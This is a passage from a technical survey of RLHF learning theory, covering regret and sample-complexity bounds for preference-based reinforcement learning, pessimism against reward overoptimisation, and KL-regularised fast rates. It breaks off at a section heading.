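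Here Ĵ is the value in the estimated model, the states and actions come from running π in that model, and V^π is the value in the true one. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error in the next-state distribution at one step changes the value by at most the total variation distance between P and P̂. If the rewards are correct and the distance is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the estimated value is off by at most 0.1.

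The *Bellman-error decomposition* starts from estimated action values instead of an estimated model. Take any functions Qₕ, with Q zero after the last step, and let π_Q be the greedy policy for them. Then

E[maxₐ Q₁(s₁, a)] − J(π_Q) = Σₕ E[Qₕ(s, a) − rₕ − maxₐ′ Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′)], with states and actions from π_Q.

If Q₁ is optimistic, the left side is at least the gap between π* and π_Q, so this gap is at most the sum of the Bellman errors along the learner's own path.

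Both identities are cases of the cancellation in Kakade and Langford's proof. The choice of the function v and the model in which the policy runs determines which identity we get.

| | Performance difference lemma | Simulation lemma | Bellman-error decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | Two policies under one model | One policy under two models | A greedy policy's estimated and true value |
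| Choice of v | Value of the other policy | Value in the other model | maxₐ Q |
| Error at each step | Advantage | Error in reward and next state | Bellman error |

Whether a proof avoids the lemma is therefore partly a matter of naming. Foster and Rakhlin include the lemma for completeness and say their main results do not need it, but they also describe the Bellman-error decomposition as a variant of it. In practice, the proofs differ in what they have to estimate. An advantage depends on how the policy acts over all the remaining steps, while a Bellman error involves one reward and one transition, so the number of times the learner has seen that transition directly limits the error.

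Their analysis of UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for finite state spaces with known rewards, uses this. The algorithm plans in the estimated model and adds a bonus of order 1/√n to any action it has tried n times in a state. Over n visits to one state and action, the bonuses add up to order √n. Each step of the episode has T visits spread over |S||A| pairs, so its bonuses total at most order √(|S||A|T), and the bound for all H steps is H times that. The basic proof adds another factor of √|S| to the bound, because the estimated transitions must be accurate for every value function the algorithm might produce. With total rewards of at most 1, the best possible rate is √(H|S||A|T), and a more careful bonus achieves it.

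### Scores for whole trajectories

The two-term bound still applies when a score is given to a whole trajectory rather than summed over steps. For example, a person might judge a robot by whether it ever returned to its starting point. The best action can then depend on everything that has happened so far, so per-step advantages exist only if the state records the full history.

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) assumes that each trajectory τ has a known d-dimensional feature vector φ(τ) and a score φ(τ)·w*, and that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its algorithm treats each policy as a unit and does the following in each round:

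1. It estimates w* by maximum likelihood.
2. It discards every policy that some other policy clearly beats, allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate.
3. From the rest, it picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier comparisons have not covered.
4. It runs both and asks a person which trajectory is better.

With high probability, π* survives the second step. The learner chooses the surviving pair with the largest uncertainty, so it is no more uncertain about how π* compares with either chosen policy than about how the two compare with each other. Each chosen policy's gap to π* is therefore at most a multiple of the pair's uncertainty. Although the learner can't run π*, it does run the chosen pair, so the elliptical potential argument bounds the total of these uncertainties.

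If the features and weights have bounded length, the regret is of order κ·d·√T up to logarithms, where κ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope. When the transitions are unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues add two terms, H²√(|S||A|dT) and H^1.5·|S|√(|A|dT). For d = 10, H = 10, 100 states, 5 actions and κ = 5, these two terms together are nearly 600 times the first, ignoring constants, so unknown transitions contribute far more to the bound than unknown preferences.

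Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, use a similar scheme without assuming a score at all. They assume that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another belongs to a known class of functions, and that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. Their regret adds up shortfalls in the probability of winning, so a policy that wins 40% of its comparisons with the best one contributes 0.1. After T rounds it is of order

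√(d_P · H · T · log N_P) + √(d_C · T · log N_C),

where N_P and N_C are the effective numbers of candidate transition models and preference functions, and d_P and d_C are their eluder dimensions. Regret in win probability is not regret in reward, but Pacchiano and colleagues prove that under their logistic model the two differ by at most a constant factor when the features and weights have length at most 1. For linear models, Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which leaves only a factor of √H in the first term and logarithms unexplained.

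### What the eluder dimension counts

The number of candidate functions determines how many labels a learner needs to fit one, but not how much it must explore to find the informative inputs. Suppose each of N candidate rewards gives 1 to a different response and 0 to all others. Even if log N is small, the learner may have to try nearly every response before it finds the good one.

The eluder dimension measures this difficulty. An input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs if two functions in the class differ by at least ε at x, although their squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of those before it. It is about d, up to logarithmic factors, for linear functions of d features, and about N for the N rewards above.

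A counting argument turns this dimension, d_E, into a regret bound. Suppose the learner keeps every candidate whose total squared distance from the best fit over past inputs is at most B.

1. For any two surviving candidates, the squared differences on past inputs add up to at most 4B.
2. If the two differ by more than ε at a new input, that input can depend on fewer than 4B/ε² separate groups of earlier inputs, because each such group uses up more than ε² of the total.
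3. Among n inputs of this kind, at least one depends on about n/d_E − 1 separate groups of its predecessors. So n is at most about d_E·(4B/ε² + 1).
4. Adding up over all values of ε, the total disagreement in T rounds is of order √(d_E·B·T).

The allowance B must be of order log N to avoid excluding the true function, and this determines the form of the terms in Chen and colleagues' bound.

### Random noise in place of a bonus

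These algorithms search over sets of policies, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is computationally inefficient. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, attribute part of this inefficiency to how such methods represent uncertainty, and explore with random noise instead.

With linear rewards, the uncertainty about a trajectory's total reward is proportional to ‖φ(τ)‖_Σ⁻¹, as in the analysis of PG-RLHF, where φ(τ) is again the sum of the features at each step. Because the length of a sum of vectors is not the sum of their lengths, no fixed bonus per step adds up to this quantity, and a planner that works backwards one step at a time cannot use it. Wu and Sun instead draw a weight vector θ from a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹. The reward φ(s, a)·θ depends only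 on a single step, so ordinary planning works, but the total for τ still has a standard deviation across draws proportional to ‖φ(τ)‖_Σ⁻¹. They add similar noise to the estimated future values, and the result is optimistic with constant probability.

In each round, the algorithm pairs a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous round's policy. It asks a person about the pair only if two random draws of the reward differ on it by more than a threshold ε on average. Over T rounds, ignoring factors other than T, setting ε = T^(−c) gives regret of order T^(1−c) with order T^(2c) questions, for c up to 1/2. With a million rounds and c = 1/2, the regret is about 1,000 and the algorithm asks a question in every round. Lowering c to 1/4 reduces the number of questions to about 1,000 but raises the regret to about 32,000. An earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve this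 trade-off in T.

The other factors are much worse. One term of the regret bound is d^8.5·H^5.5·γ³, where γ is at least √κ and κ grows as e^H. With d = H = 10, this term alone exceeds 10²⁰. The theorem proves that low regret and polynomial running time are compatible in linear MDPs, but it can't be used to predict how many rounds a real system would need.

For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling. The learner draws a complete model, rewards and transitions, from its Bayesian posterior and plans as if that model were true. Given the data so far, the drawn model and the true one have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret is therefore the average difference between the value of the learner's policy in the drawn model and its true value, and the algorithm needs no bonus. This difference has two parts. The transition error is the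 difference in a single policy's value under two transition models, as in the simulation lemma. The other part is the reward error. Because the learner chose its previous policy before the draw, the reward error on that policy averages to zero, so the proof can subtract it without changing the expected regret. This leaves an error in the difference between two policies' rewards, and comparisons give information about that difference.

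The guarantee is an average over the prior, so it doesn't cover every possible task. The regret is of order εT + H²·d₁(P)·√(T log N_P) + κ·d₁(R)·√(T log N_R), where P is the class of transition models and R is the class of reward differences between trajectories. The dimension d₁ is a variant of the eluder dimension that uses absolute differences and is never larger than the usual one.

### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

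A learner with a fixed dataset can't correct its own optimism, so it needs a lower estimate of each policy's value. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, treat a whole response as one action and score each policy by

F(π) = minimum over candidate rewards r of { G_r(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + λ·L(r) }.

Here G_r(π) is the reward of π minus that of a baseline policy, and L(r) is the average log loss of r on the M recorded comparisons. The minimising r has the same role as the adversarial reward in APPO. The analysis assumes an oracle that returns the learned policy π̂, an exact maximiser of F. The proof takes four steps.

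1. F(π̂) is at least F(π*), because π̂ maximises F.
2. F(π̂) is at most G_r*(π̂) − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) + λ·L(r*), because r* is one of the candidates.
3. Combining these, the gap is at most the largest value over r of G_r*(π*) − G_r(π*) + λ·(L(r*) − L(r)), plus β·KL(π*‖π_ref). The responses of π̂ no longer appear.
4. If r misjudges reward differences in the data by Δ (root mean square), the first part is at most C·Δ, where C measures how well the data cover π*. But such an r also fits worse, by at least 2Δ²/κ² minus a sampling error of 3·log(N/δ)/M. The worst case is a compromise between the two.

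The resulting bound, with N candidate rewards and failure probability δ, is

gap ≤ κ²C²/(8λ) + 3λ·log(N/δ)/M + β·KL(π*‖π_ref).

APPO needed the lemma for the difference between π* and the learner under the adversary's reward. Steps 1 and 2 use exact maximisation instead.

The best λ makes the first two terms proportional to C/√M, but it depends on C, which is unknown. Liu and colleagues choose λ without it, so their bound grows as C² + 1. At C = 10, this makes the first two terms about five times as large, and offsetting that takes about 25 times as many comparisons. They also use (1 + e^R)² for κ, where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 5 this is about 22,000, but their argument works equally well with the reciprocal of the true smallest slope, which is about 150. They bound C by the largest probability ratio between the pairs that matter and the pairs in the data, but the Cauchy–Schwarz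 inequality gives a tighter bound, the square root of that ratio.

Liu and colleagues set β = 1/√M, so the KL penalty adds KL(π*‖π_ref)/√M to a bound on plain reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that an adversarial reward makes the penalty unnecessary. They restrict the learner to best-of-n policies, which draw n responses from a base model and return the one that a given reward ranks highest. For any reward r, the best such policy is by definition the one that ranks by r, so finding it takes no training. With Liu and colleagues' coverage coefficient, the same proof gives the same bound without the KL term.

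In exchange, the comparator must also be a best-of-n policy. Such a policy makes no response more than n times as likely as the base model does, so for n = 64 the comparator's KL divergence from that model is at most ln 64, or about 4.2. The method must still search for the worst-case reward, and in practice Xu and colleagues approximate this search by gradient descent.

They also trained a summarisation model of about a billion parameters using PPO without a KL penalty. The theorem doesn't cover the resulting policies, because they are not best-of-n policies. With an ordinary learned reward, a judge model rated the summaries above human ones only 7.2% of the time. With the pessimistic reward, the figure was 40.8%, at a divergence of 114 from the reference policy. This is good evidence that pessimism can prevent overoptimisation, but weak evidence that it should replace the KL penalty, since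 the ordinary reward with that penalty reached 40.2%.

### Stability instead of a count of candidates

The offline bounds contain log N, which is hard to interpret for a neural network. Bounds based on algorithmic stability depend instead on how much the learned reward changes when one comparison in the dataset changes. Suppose we fit a reward that is linear in known features by logistic regression, with a penalty of λ‖w‖² on the weights. Suppose also that feature differences have length at most ρ and the weights have length at most W, so no reward difference exceeds R = ρW.

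1. Replacing one of the M comparisons moves the fitted weights by at most 2ρ/(λM), because the penalty resists large moves. The loss on any comparison changes by at most 2ρ²/(λM).
2. A new comparison has the same distribution as those in the dataset. The expected loss on new data therefore exceeds the expected loss on the training data by at most the same amount.
3. The fit does at least as well on its penalised objective as the true weights do. Its expected extra loss on new data is thus at most λW² + 2ρ²/(λM), or R√(8/M) with the best λ.

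The bound doesn't depend on the number of features. But the extra loss shrinks only as 1/√M, while the maximum-likelihood guarantee for a finite class shrinks as 1/M. Since the loss grows as the square of the reward error, halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed under the finite-class guarantee. For R = 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the stability bound requires about 8 million comparisons, against about 70,000 for a class of 1,000 candidates. Using the errors on the data to bound those on π* and π̂ still requires coverage or pessimism.

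### A reward-based algorithm as a black box

All of these methods build preferences into the learning algorithm. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, leave the algorithm unchanged and put an interface between it and the person. The interface supplies the numerical rewards that the algorithm normally takes as input.

The interface keeps a set of candidate rewards that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm queries a trajectory τ, the interface checks how much the candidates differ on the reward difference between τ and a fixed trajectory τ₀. If they differ by less than 2ε₀, it returns any candidate's value for that difference without requesting human feedback. Otherwise it has people compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the share of votes into a reward difference by inverting the logistic function, and discards the candidates that no longer fit.

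The eluder dimension d_E limits how many trajectories need votes. Any two surviving candidates differ by at most ε₀ in total on the trajectories already put to a vote. A new trajectory triggers a vote when two surviving candidates differ on it by at least 2ε₀. Each such trajectory is therefore independent of its predecessors, so there can be at most d_E of them. Each needs about d_E·κ²/ε₀² votes, so people answer on the order of d_E²κ²/ε₀² questions. This total depends on the number of episodes only through the accuracy the algorithm needs.

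The algorithm has to tolerate small errors in its rewards, and the two-term bound gives their allowable size. If every step's reward is off by at most e, each policy's value is off by at most eH, and a policy within ε/2 of the best under the erroneous rewards has a true gap of at most ε/2 + 2eH. An error of at most ε/(4H) per step therefore keeps this gap within ε. The argument requires the errors to belong to one fixed reward function, which the interface ensures by storing each answer and returning it again when the algorithm repeats a query.

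Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences needs no separate theory, because it takes the same number of episodes as learning from observed rewards and adds only the questions people must answer. Standard algorithms, however, expect a reward at every step, so people have to compare single actions in particular states. If they compare whole trajectories instead, the black-box algorithm must be one that learns from a single total reward per episode. The number of questions can also be very large. With single-step rewards between 0 and 1, d_E = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 400 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

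The reduction itself does not use the performance difference lemma, but the RL algorithm it calls as a black box may. The guarantee for a policy gradient method probably relies on the lemma, while the guarantee for UCB-VI uses the Bellman-error decomposition instead.

Wang and colleagues also prove that some noise in the answers is essential. Suppose that people always choose the better trajectory, and that three outcomes have rewards 0, x and 1, with x between 0 and 1. Any number of comparisons will reveal only the order of the three. The learner therefore cannot tell whether a certain x is better than an even chance of 0 or 1, because that depends on whether x is above 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it can estimate x from how often people pick the worse outcome.

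## The KL penalty in one-step problems and faster rates

The two-term bound does not use the fact that the KL penalty makes learning easier. Without the penalty, a tiny error in the learned reward can switch the best policy from one response to another. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, so a small error produces a policy that is only slightly wrong. In one-step problems, an exact formula for the gap shows how much this helps.

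### The Gibbs policy and the exact gap

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. For any reward r, the Gibbs policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_r, where Z_r = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z_r. If we substitute this into the KL-regularised objective for r, then for every policy π

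E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z_r − β KL(π‖π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π_r. The Gibbs policy is therefore the unique maximiser, with value β log Z_r. For the true reward r*, the maximiser is the comparator π*, and subtracting the value of π from the value of π* gives

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

This is the learner-state form of the performance difference lemma for H = 1, with the penalty counted as part of the reward. A response y earns r*(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and the best achievable value is β log Z_r*. The shortfall is β log(π(y)/π*(y)), which averages to β KL(π‖π*) over the learner's responses.

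### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Suppose the learner follows the Gibbs policy π̂ for an estimated reward r̂, and let Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y). The identity becomes

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − β log(Z_r̂/Z_r*).

To see how the gap depends on the size of the error, let πᵤ be the Gibbs policy for r* + uΔ and raise u from 0 to 1. The derivative of the gap with respect to u is u · Var_πᵤ(Δ)/β, so

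J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ u · Var_πᵤ(Δ) du.

When the errors are small, πᵤ is close to π*, and the gap is about Var_π*(Δ)/(2β). If no reward is off by more than m, the gap is at most m²/(2β). Adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change the variance, so the constant that comparisons cannot determine causes no loss.

If the only two responses, A and B, have true rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, the best policy picks A with probability 0.731. A learner who estimates the difference in reward as 0.5 picks A with probability 0.622 and loses 0.028. Halving the error, with an estimate of 0.75, raises the probability to 0.679 and cuts the loss by a factor of 4.2, to 0.0066. The small-error formula gives losses of 0.025 and 0.0061.

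If M comparisons cover the relevant policies, the gap therefore shrinks as 1/M, like the mean squared error of the fitted reward. The two-term bound usually gives a rate of 1/√M. At the faster rate, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε².

### Where earlier proofs lost the faster rate

Earlier analyses of optimistic learning with a KL penalty gave regret bounds of order √T, the same as without the penalty. Zhao and colleagues explain this with the three-part split of the gap. Those analyses dropped two of the parts, the reward error on the comparator and the optimisation error, because neither is positive under optimism. They bounded the third part, the reward error on the learner, by twice the average bonus, which adds up to order √T.

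Zhao and colleagues attribute the slow rate to dropping the optimisation error, which contains the KL terms. By the identity, this error equals −β KL(π*‖π̂), and for small errors its magnitude is about the same as the gap. Dropping it alone would therefore only double the bound. Also dropping the reward error on the comparator loosens the bound more, because that error nearly cancels the reward error on the learner when the two policies are close.

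In the two-response example, suppose the learner has the right reward for A but overestimates B by 0.5. The expected reward error under the learner's policy is 0.5 · 0.378 = 0.189, almost seven times the true gap of 0.028. Subtracting the expected error under the comparator's policy, 0.5 · 0.269, would reduce the bound to 0.054. If the overestimate is 0.25, the expected error under the learner's policy is 0.080, but the true gap is only 0.0066.

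### Four steps to logarithmic regret

KL-UCB, the one-step algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, receives a noisy numerical reward for each response. In every round it fits r̂ to past rewards by least squares and adds a bonus b(y), which is large when the candidate rewards that fit the data disagree about y. It samples from the Gibbs policy for r̂ + b. In the proof that follows, Δ now stands for r̂ + b − r*, and π̂ is the current round's policy.

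1. Write the gap in terms of the log-normalisers, as E_π̂[Δ] − β(log Z_(r̂+b) − log Z_r*).
2. Differentiate it. Raising the estimated reward of y changes the gap at the rate π̂(y) · (Δ(y) − E_π̂[Δ])/β. By the mean value theorem, the gap equals u · Var_πᵤ(Δ)/β for some u between 0 and 1, and this is at most u · E_πᵤ[Δ²]/β.
3. The learner never samples from πᵤ, so the data say little about this average directly. But optimism makes Δ at least zero everywhere. As u grows, πᵤ shifts probability towards responses with larger Δ, so the average of Δ² grows as well. Its value at u = 1 is therefore an upper bound, and there πᵤ is the learner's own policy.
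4. Since Δ is at most 2b, the gap is at most (4/β) · E_π̂[b²]. If bonuses shrink as 1/√t, their squares shrink as 1/t and add up to order log T.

With N candidate rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is of order

(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ),

where d is a version of the eluder dimension that adds up squared uncertainties. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises the logarithm from 19 to 24, while √T grows tenfold. For linear rewards, d itself grows as log T, so the regret is of order log² T.

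Zhao and colleagues only remark that the result should extend to comparisons. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) carry out the extension in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*. Their learner takes one response from the Gibbs policy for r̂ and the other from a second policy, which gives a bonus to responses whose reward relative to the first policy is uncertain. For rewards between 0 and R, the regret of the second policy is of order e^(2R) · d · log(NT/δ)/β. The factor e^(2R) again comes from the logistic curve. Wu and colleagues note that computing such bonuses is often intractable when the class of rewards is large.

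These bounds assume that the true reward is one of the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, assume instead that some candidate is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. Their regret bound for numerical rewards contains extra terms in ζ, and the learner must know ζ to compute their bonuses. By the variance formula, even a learner who found the best candidate could lose up to ζ²/(2β) per round. For ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0125 per round, or 125 over 10,000 rounds. More data cannot remove this loss, but the penalty makes it smaller than the 2ζ = 0.1 per round that the two-term bound allows.

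### Coverage in place of optimism

Good coverage, like optimism, solves the problem of the unknown policy πᵤ in step 3. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* measures coverage by D², which is based on the difference between two candidate rewards after subtracting a constant for each prompt. D² is the largest factor by which the square of this difference at one response can exceed its average over the reference policy's responses. The paper's algorithm has two stages.

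1. Sample responses from π_ref, fit a reward to the feedback and form its Gibbs policy.
2. Sample new responses from that policy, refit the reward to all the data and return the new Gibbs policy.

The first stage needs only enough data to bring every reward error down to β, which takes on the order of D²/β² samples. Any reward between r* and the final estimate is then within 2β of the first estimate. Its Gibbs policy therefore makes no response more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the policy that generates the second batch. The second batch thus covers πᵤ whatever u is, and on the order of 1/(βε) further samples reduce the gap to ε. The total is of order

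(D²/β² + 1/(βε)) · log N.

Coverage here adds to the number of samples required instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each of the two terms is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The same paper proves a bound of order C/(βε), where C is the largest ratio of a policy's probabilities to those of π_ref, taken over policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref. This bound requires π_ref to cover fewer policies, but with C = 100 and the same β and ε, it is a million.

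If people compare responses instead of scoring them, both stages need about e^R times as many samples. The paper proves lower bounds of order min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} · log N for both kinds of feedback, so the 1/ε rate is the best possible for small ε. The lower bound for comparisons does not contain e^R, so it does not show whether that factor is necessary.

D² must be finite for every response a policy could produce, including bad ones, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

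### Greedy sampling

A Gibbs policy gives positive probability to every response that π_ref can produce. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two Gibbs policies' probabilities for the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). Every policy the learner has used therefore covers every policy it might use later. In their September 2026 analysis of greedy sampling, Wang and colleagues use this fact to remove both the bonus and the eluder dimension.

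Their learner samples from the Gibbs policy for the current r̂. By step 2 of the earlier proof, the gap in round t is at most E_πᵤ[Δ²]/β for some intermediate policy πᵤ. The least-squares fit ensures that the expected squared errors under the t − 1 past policies sum to at most 72 log(2NT³/δ). At least one of those policies therefore has an expected squared error of at most this total divided by t − 1, and switching from its responses to those of πᵤ multiplies the error by at most e^(2/β). The gap in round t is therefore of order (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log(NT/δ)/t. Summing over rounds adds another factor of log T.

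A bound of the same order holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons when the second response in each pair comes from π_ref. Since rewards are at most 1, the logistic function adds only a constant factor.

For a million rounds, this bound is better than KL-UCB's if the eluder dimension exceeds roughly 100 at β = 1, or 750 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the threshold is almost 7 billion. A weak penalty makes greedy sampling risky because an underestimated response may become so unlikely that the learner rarely gets the data to correct its estimate. Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms on a small task with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, using numerical feedback. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, but KL-UCB overtook it when the penalty was weak.

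### Fixed datasets and single-policy coverage

With a fixed dataset, pessimism reverses the direction of step 3. If the learner subtracts enough from r̂ that it never overestimates a response, Δ is at most zero everywhere. As u grows, πᵤ now shifts probability away from the responses with large errors, so the average of Δ² is largest at u = 0, where πᵤ is the comparator. The variance formula then gives

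J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_π*[Δ²]/(2β).

Only the comparator's responses appear in the bound, so single-policy concentrability is enough for the faster rate. Pessimism without the KL penalty also needs only this condition, but its bound contains the average of |Δ| instead of that of Δ².

For comparisons, Wu and colleagues prove a gap of order

(1/β) · D*² · e^R · log(N/δ)/M,

where D*² averages the reward-based coverage ratio over the comparator's responses. Their main interest is privacy. Each person reverses their answer with probability p before handing it over, so the learner can't be sure of anyone's true preference. This multiplies the required number of comparisons by 1/(1 − 2p)², which is about 4.7 for p = 0.27. In this private setting they also prove a lower bound that grows with C*, the comparator's largest probability ratio. The proof uses the KL identity to turn a lower bound on the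 gap into the problem of telling similar policies apart.

### Which comparisons reduce the gap

A policy with adjustable parameters θ gives another quadratic form. If θ* are the parameters of the best policy, then for θ close to θ*

J_β(π*) − J_β(π_θ) ≈ (β/2) · (θ − θ*)ᵀ I (θ − θ*).

Here I is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ssᵀ over responses drawn from π*, where s is the gradient of log π_θ(y) at θ*. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that on a bounded set of parameters, the gap lies between two fixed multiples of this quadratic form. An error in a direction that hardly changes the probabilities of likely responses therefore has little effect on the gap.

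This suggests which pairs of responses to send to annotators. After n comparisons, the errors in θ have a covariance of order Σ⁻¹/n, where Σ is the average of ggᵀ over the chosen pairs, and g is the gradient of the reward difference that the policy implies for a pair. The gap is then of order tr(I Σ⁻¹)/n. For direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, Han and colleagues prove an upper bound of this order. They also prove a lower bound of the same order that holds for every method, on average over a prior for θ*.

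Developers can therefore generate many responses cheaply and pay for labels only on the pairs that minimise the trace. Since θ* is unknown, Han and colleagues use the parameters of the reference policy instead. In synthetic tests with a concentrated reference policy, these pairs gave smaller gaps than uniformly chosen ones. Choosing the responses that the reference policy favours did worst, because those comparisons give little information about other responses.

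### Forward KL and other divergences

The penalty used so far, KL(π‖π_ref), is known as reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), penalises a policy for giving up responses that the reference policy produces. Its best policy is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r*(y)),

with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one response has reward 1 and a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the reference, every other response has reward 0, and β = 0.1. Under reverse KL, the best policy produces the good response with probability 0.00002. Under forward KL, the probability is about 0.9.

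Such large changes in probability cause trouble for the mean-value argument. Under forward KL it bounds the gap by

(1/(2β)) · Σ_y πᵤ(y)² · Δ(y)²/π_ref(y),

for some unknown u. Each squared error now carries an extra factor πᵤ/π_ref, and pessimism no longer guarantees that the sum is largest at the comparator. Suppose π_ref picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the true rewards are 0.3 and 0.94, and β = 0.4. The comparator then picks each half the time. A pessimistic learner who estimates rewards of 0 and 0.74 has underestimated A by more, so it picks B more often, with probability 0.557. But B already had the higher ratio to π_ref, and the sum rises from 0.125 under π* to 0.144 under π̂. Covering the comparator is therefore not enough for this argument.

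In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) identify this failure and replace the mean-value argument. Let g = r* − r̂, which is never negative when r̂ is pessimistic, and let v = 1 − π̂/π*.

1. The exact gap is β · E_π_ref[φ(v)], where φ(v) = −v − log(1 − v). This is the forward-KL counterpart of the KL identity.
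2. The two-term bound says that the gap is at most Σ_y π*(y) · g(y) · v(y).
3. The Fenchel–Young inequality bounds a product by a sum, here zv ≤ φ(v) + z − log(1 + z). With z = 2π*g/(βπ_ref), it shows that twice the gap is at most the gap itself plus β · E_π_ref[z − log(1 + z)].
4. Subtract one gap from both sides. Since z is never negative, z − log(1 + z) is at most z²/2, so the gap is at most (2/β) · Σ_y π*(y)² · g(y)²/π_ref(y).

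The sum again involves only the comparator, not the intermediate policies. For numerical rewards, the required number of samples is of order C* · D*² · log N/(βε), where the coverage coefficients now refer to the forward-KL comparator. A lower bound for finite sets of prompts and responses confirms the dependence on β and ε, but not on coverage.

Online learning allows a simpler repair, though it loosens the bound. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from comparisons with penalties of the form E_π_ref[f(π/π_ref)], where f is convex. It replaces the factor that varies between responses with its largest value, which leaves a plain average of Δ². Optimism then makes this average largest at the learner's own policy, as before. The regret is of order (1/β) · C_f · d · log(NT/δ), where C_f is the largest value of 1/(ρ f″(ρ)) over the ratios ρ = π_r(y)/π_ref(y)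 that the candidate rewards, or mixtures of them, can produce.

For reverse KL, C_f is 1. Adding a chi-squared penalty to reverse KL makes C_f at most 1, because the combined penalty curves more sharply. For forward KL, C_f is the largest ratio ρ, which is all-policy concentrability. In the example with the rare response, C_f is about 900 million. The regret still grows only logarithmically in T, but a bound with a constant this large is useless for any realistic number of rounds.

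### When the penalty is weak

The faster rates all depend on β. The table below gives the order of each bound for rewards between 0 and R. The column for numerical rewards treats R as a constant.

| Method | Numerical rewards | Comparisons | As β tends to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (regret) | d · log(NT)/β | e^(2R) times as large | Grows as 1/β, but a separate bound of order √(dT) takes over |
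| Greedy sampling (regret, R = 1) | e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT)/β | Same order | Grows exponentially in 1/β |
| Two-stage sampling (samples) | (D²/β² + 1/(βε)) · log N | e^R times as large | Grows as 1/β² |
| Pessimism with reverse KL (samples) | D*² · log N/(βε) | e^R times as large | Grows as 1/β, while lower bounds level off at 1/ε² |
| Pessimism with forward KL (samples) | C* · D*² · log N/(βε) | Only a 1/ε² rate, from earlier work | Grows as 1/β, but a separate bound of order 1/ε² takes over |

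The factor 1/β comes from the quadratic bound. If no reward is off by more than m, this bound limits the gap to m²/(2β), while the two-term bound limits it to 2m. The quadratic bound is smaller only when m is below 4β. At β = 0.01, the learner therefore has to know every reward to within 0.04 before the penalty improves the guarantee. The lower bounds for two-stage sampling similarly change from 1/ε² to 1/(βε) once the target ε falls below β.

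For optimistic learning with rewards of at most 1, Wang and colleagues prove the two bounds together, for both kinds of feedback. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order min{d/β, √(dT)}, so the logarithmic bound, d/β, is smaller after about d/β² rounds. With d = 10, that is 1,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 100,000 at β = 0.01.

The two-stage bound grows as 1/β² more because of the method of proof than because of the problem's difficulty. If π_ref covers every policy, the older argument gives a bound of order 1/ε² that doesn't depend on β. In the parametric bound of Han and colleagues, Σ shrinks as β² for fixed policy parameters, so the estimated gap grows as 1/β. But the best policy's log-probability ratios also grow as 1/β, so a sufficiently small β violates the assumption that they stay within fixed limits.

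A developer who cares about plain reward cannot keep the faster rate by making β small. For any policy π whose KL divergence from π_ref is K,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ βK + [J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂)].

We can bring the left side down to ε by setting β = ε/(2K) and learning until the regularised gap is ε/2. A sample size of order 1/(β · gap) is then of order 4K/ε², which is the slow rate again.

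## The KL penalty over many steps

In a one-step problem, the regularised gap is exactly β KL(π̂‖π*), which makes the loss quadratic in the reward error. The same identity holds over H steps, where it is the performance difference lemma with the KL penalty included. The faster rate that follows from the quadratic dependence also holds over H steps, but most known proofs give bounds with extra factors of H.

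### The gap as a divergence between trajectories

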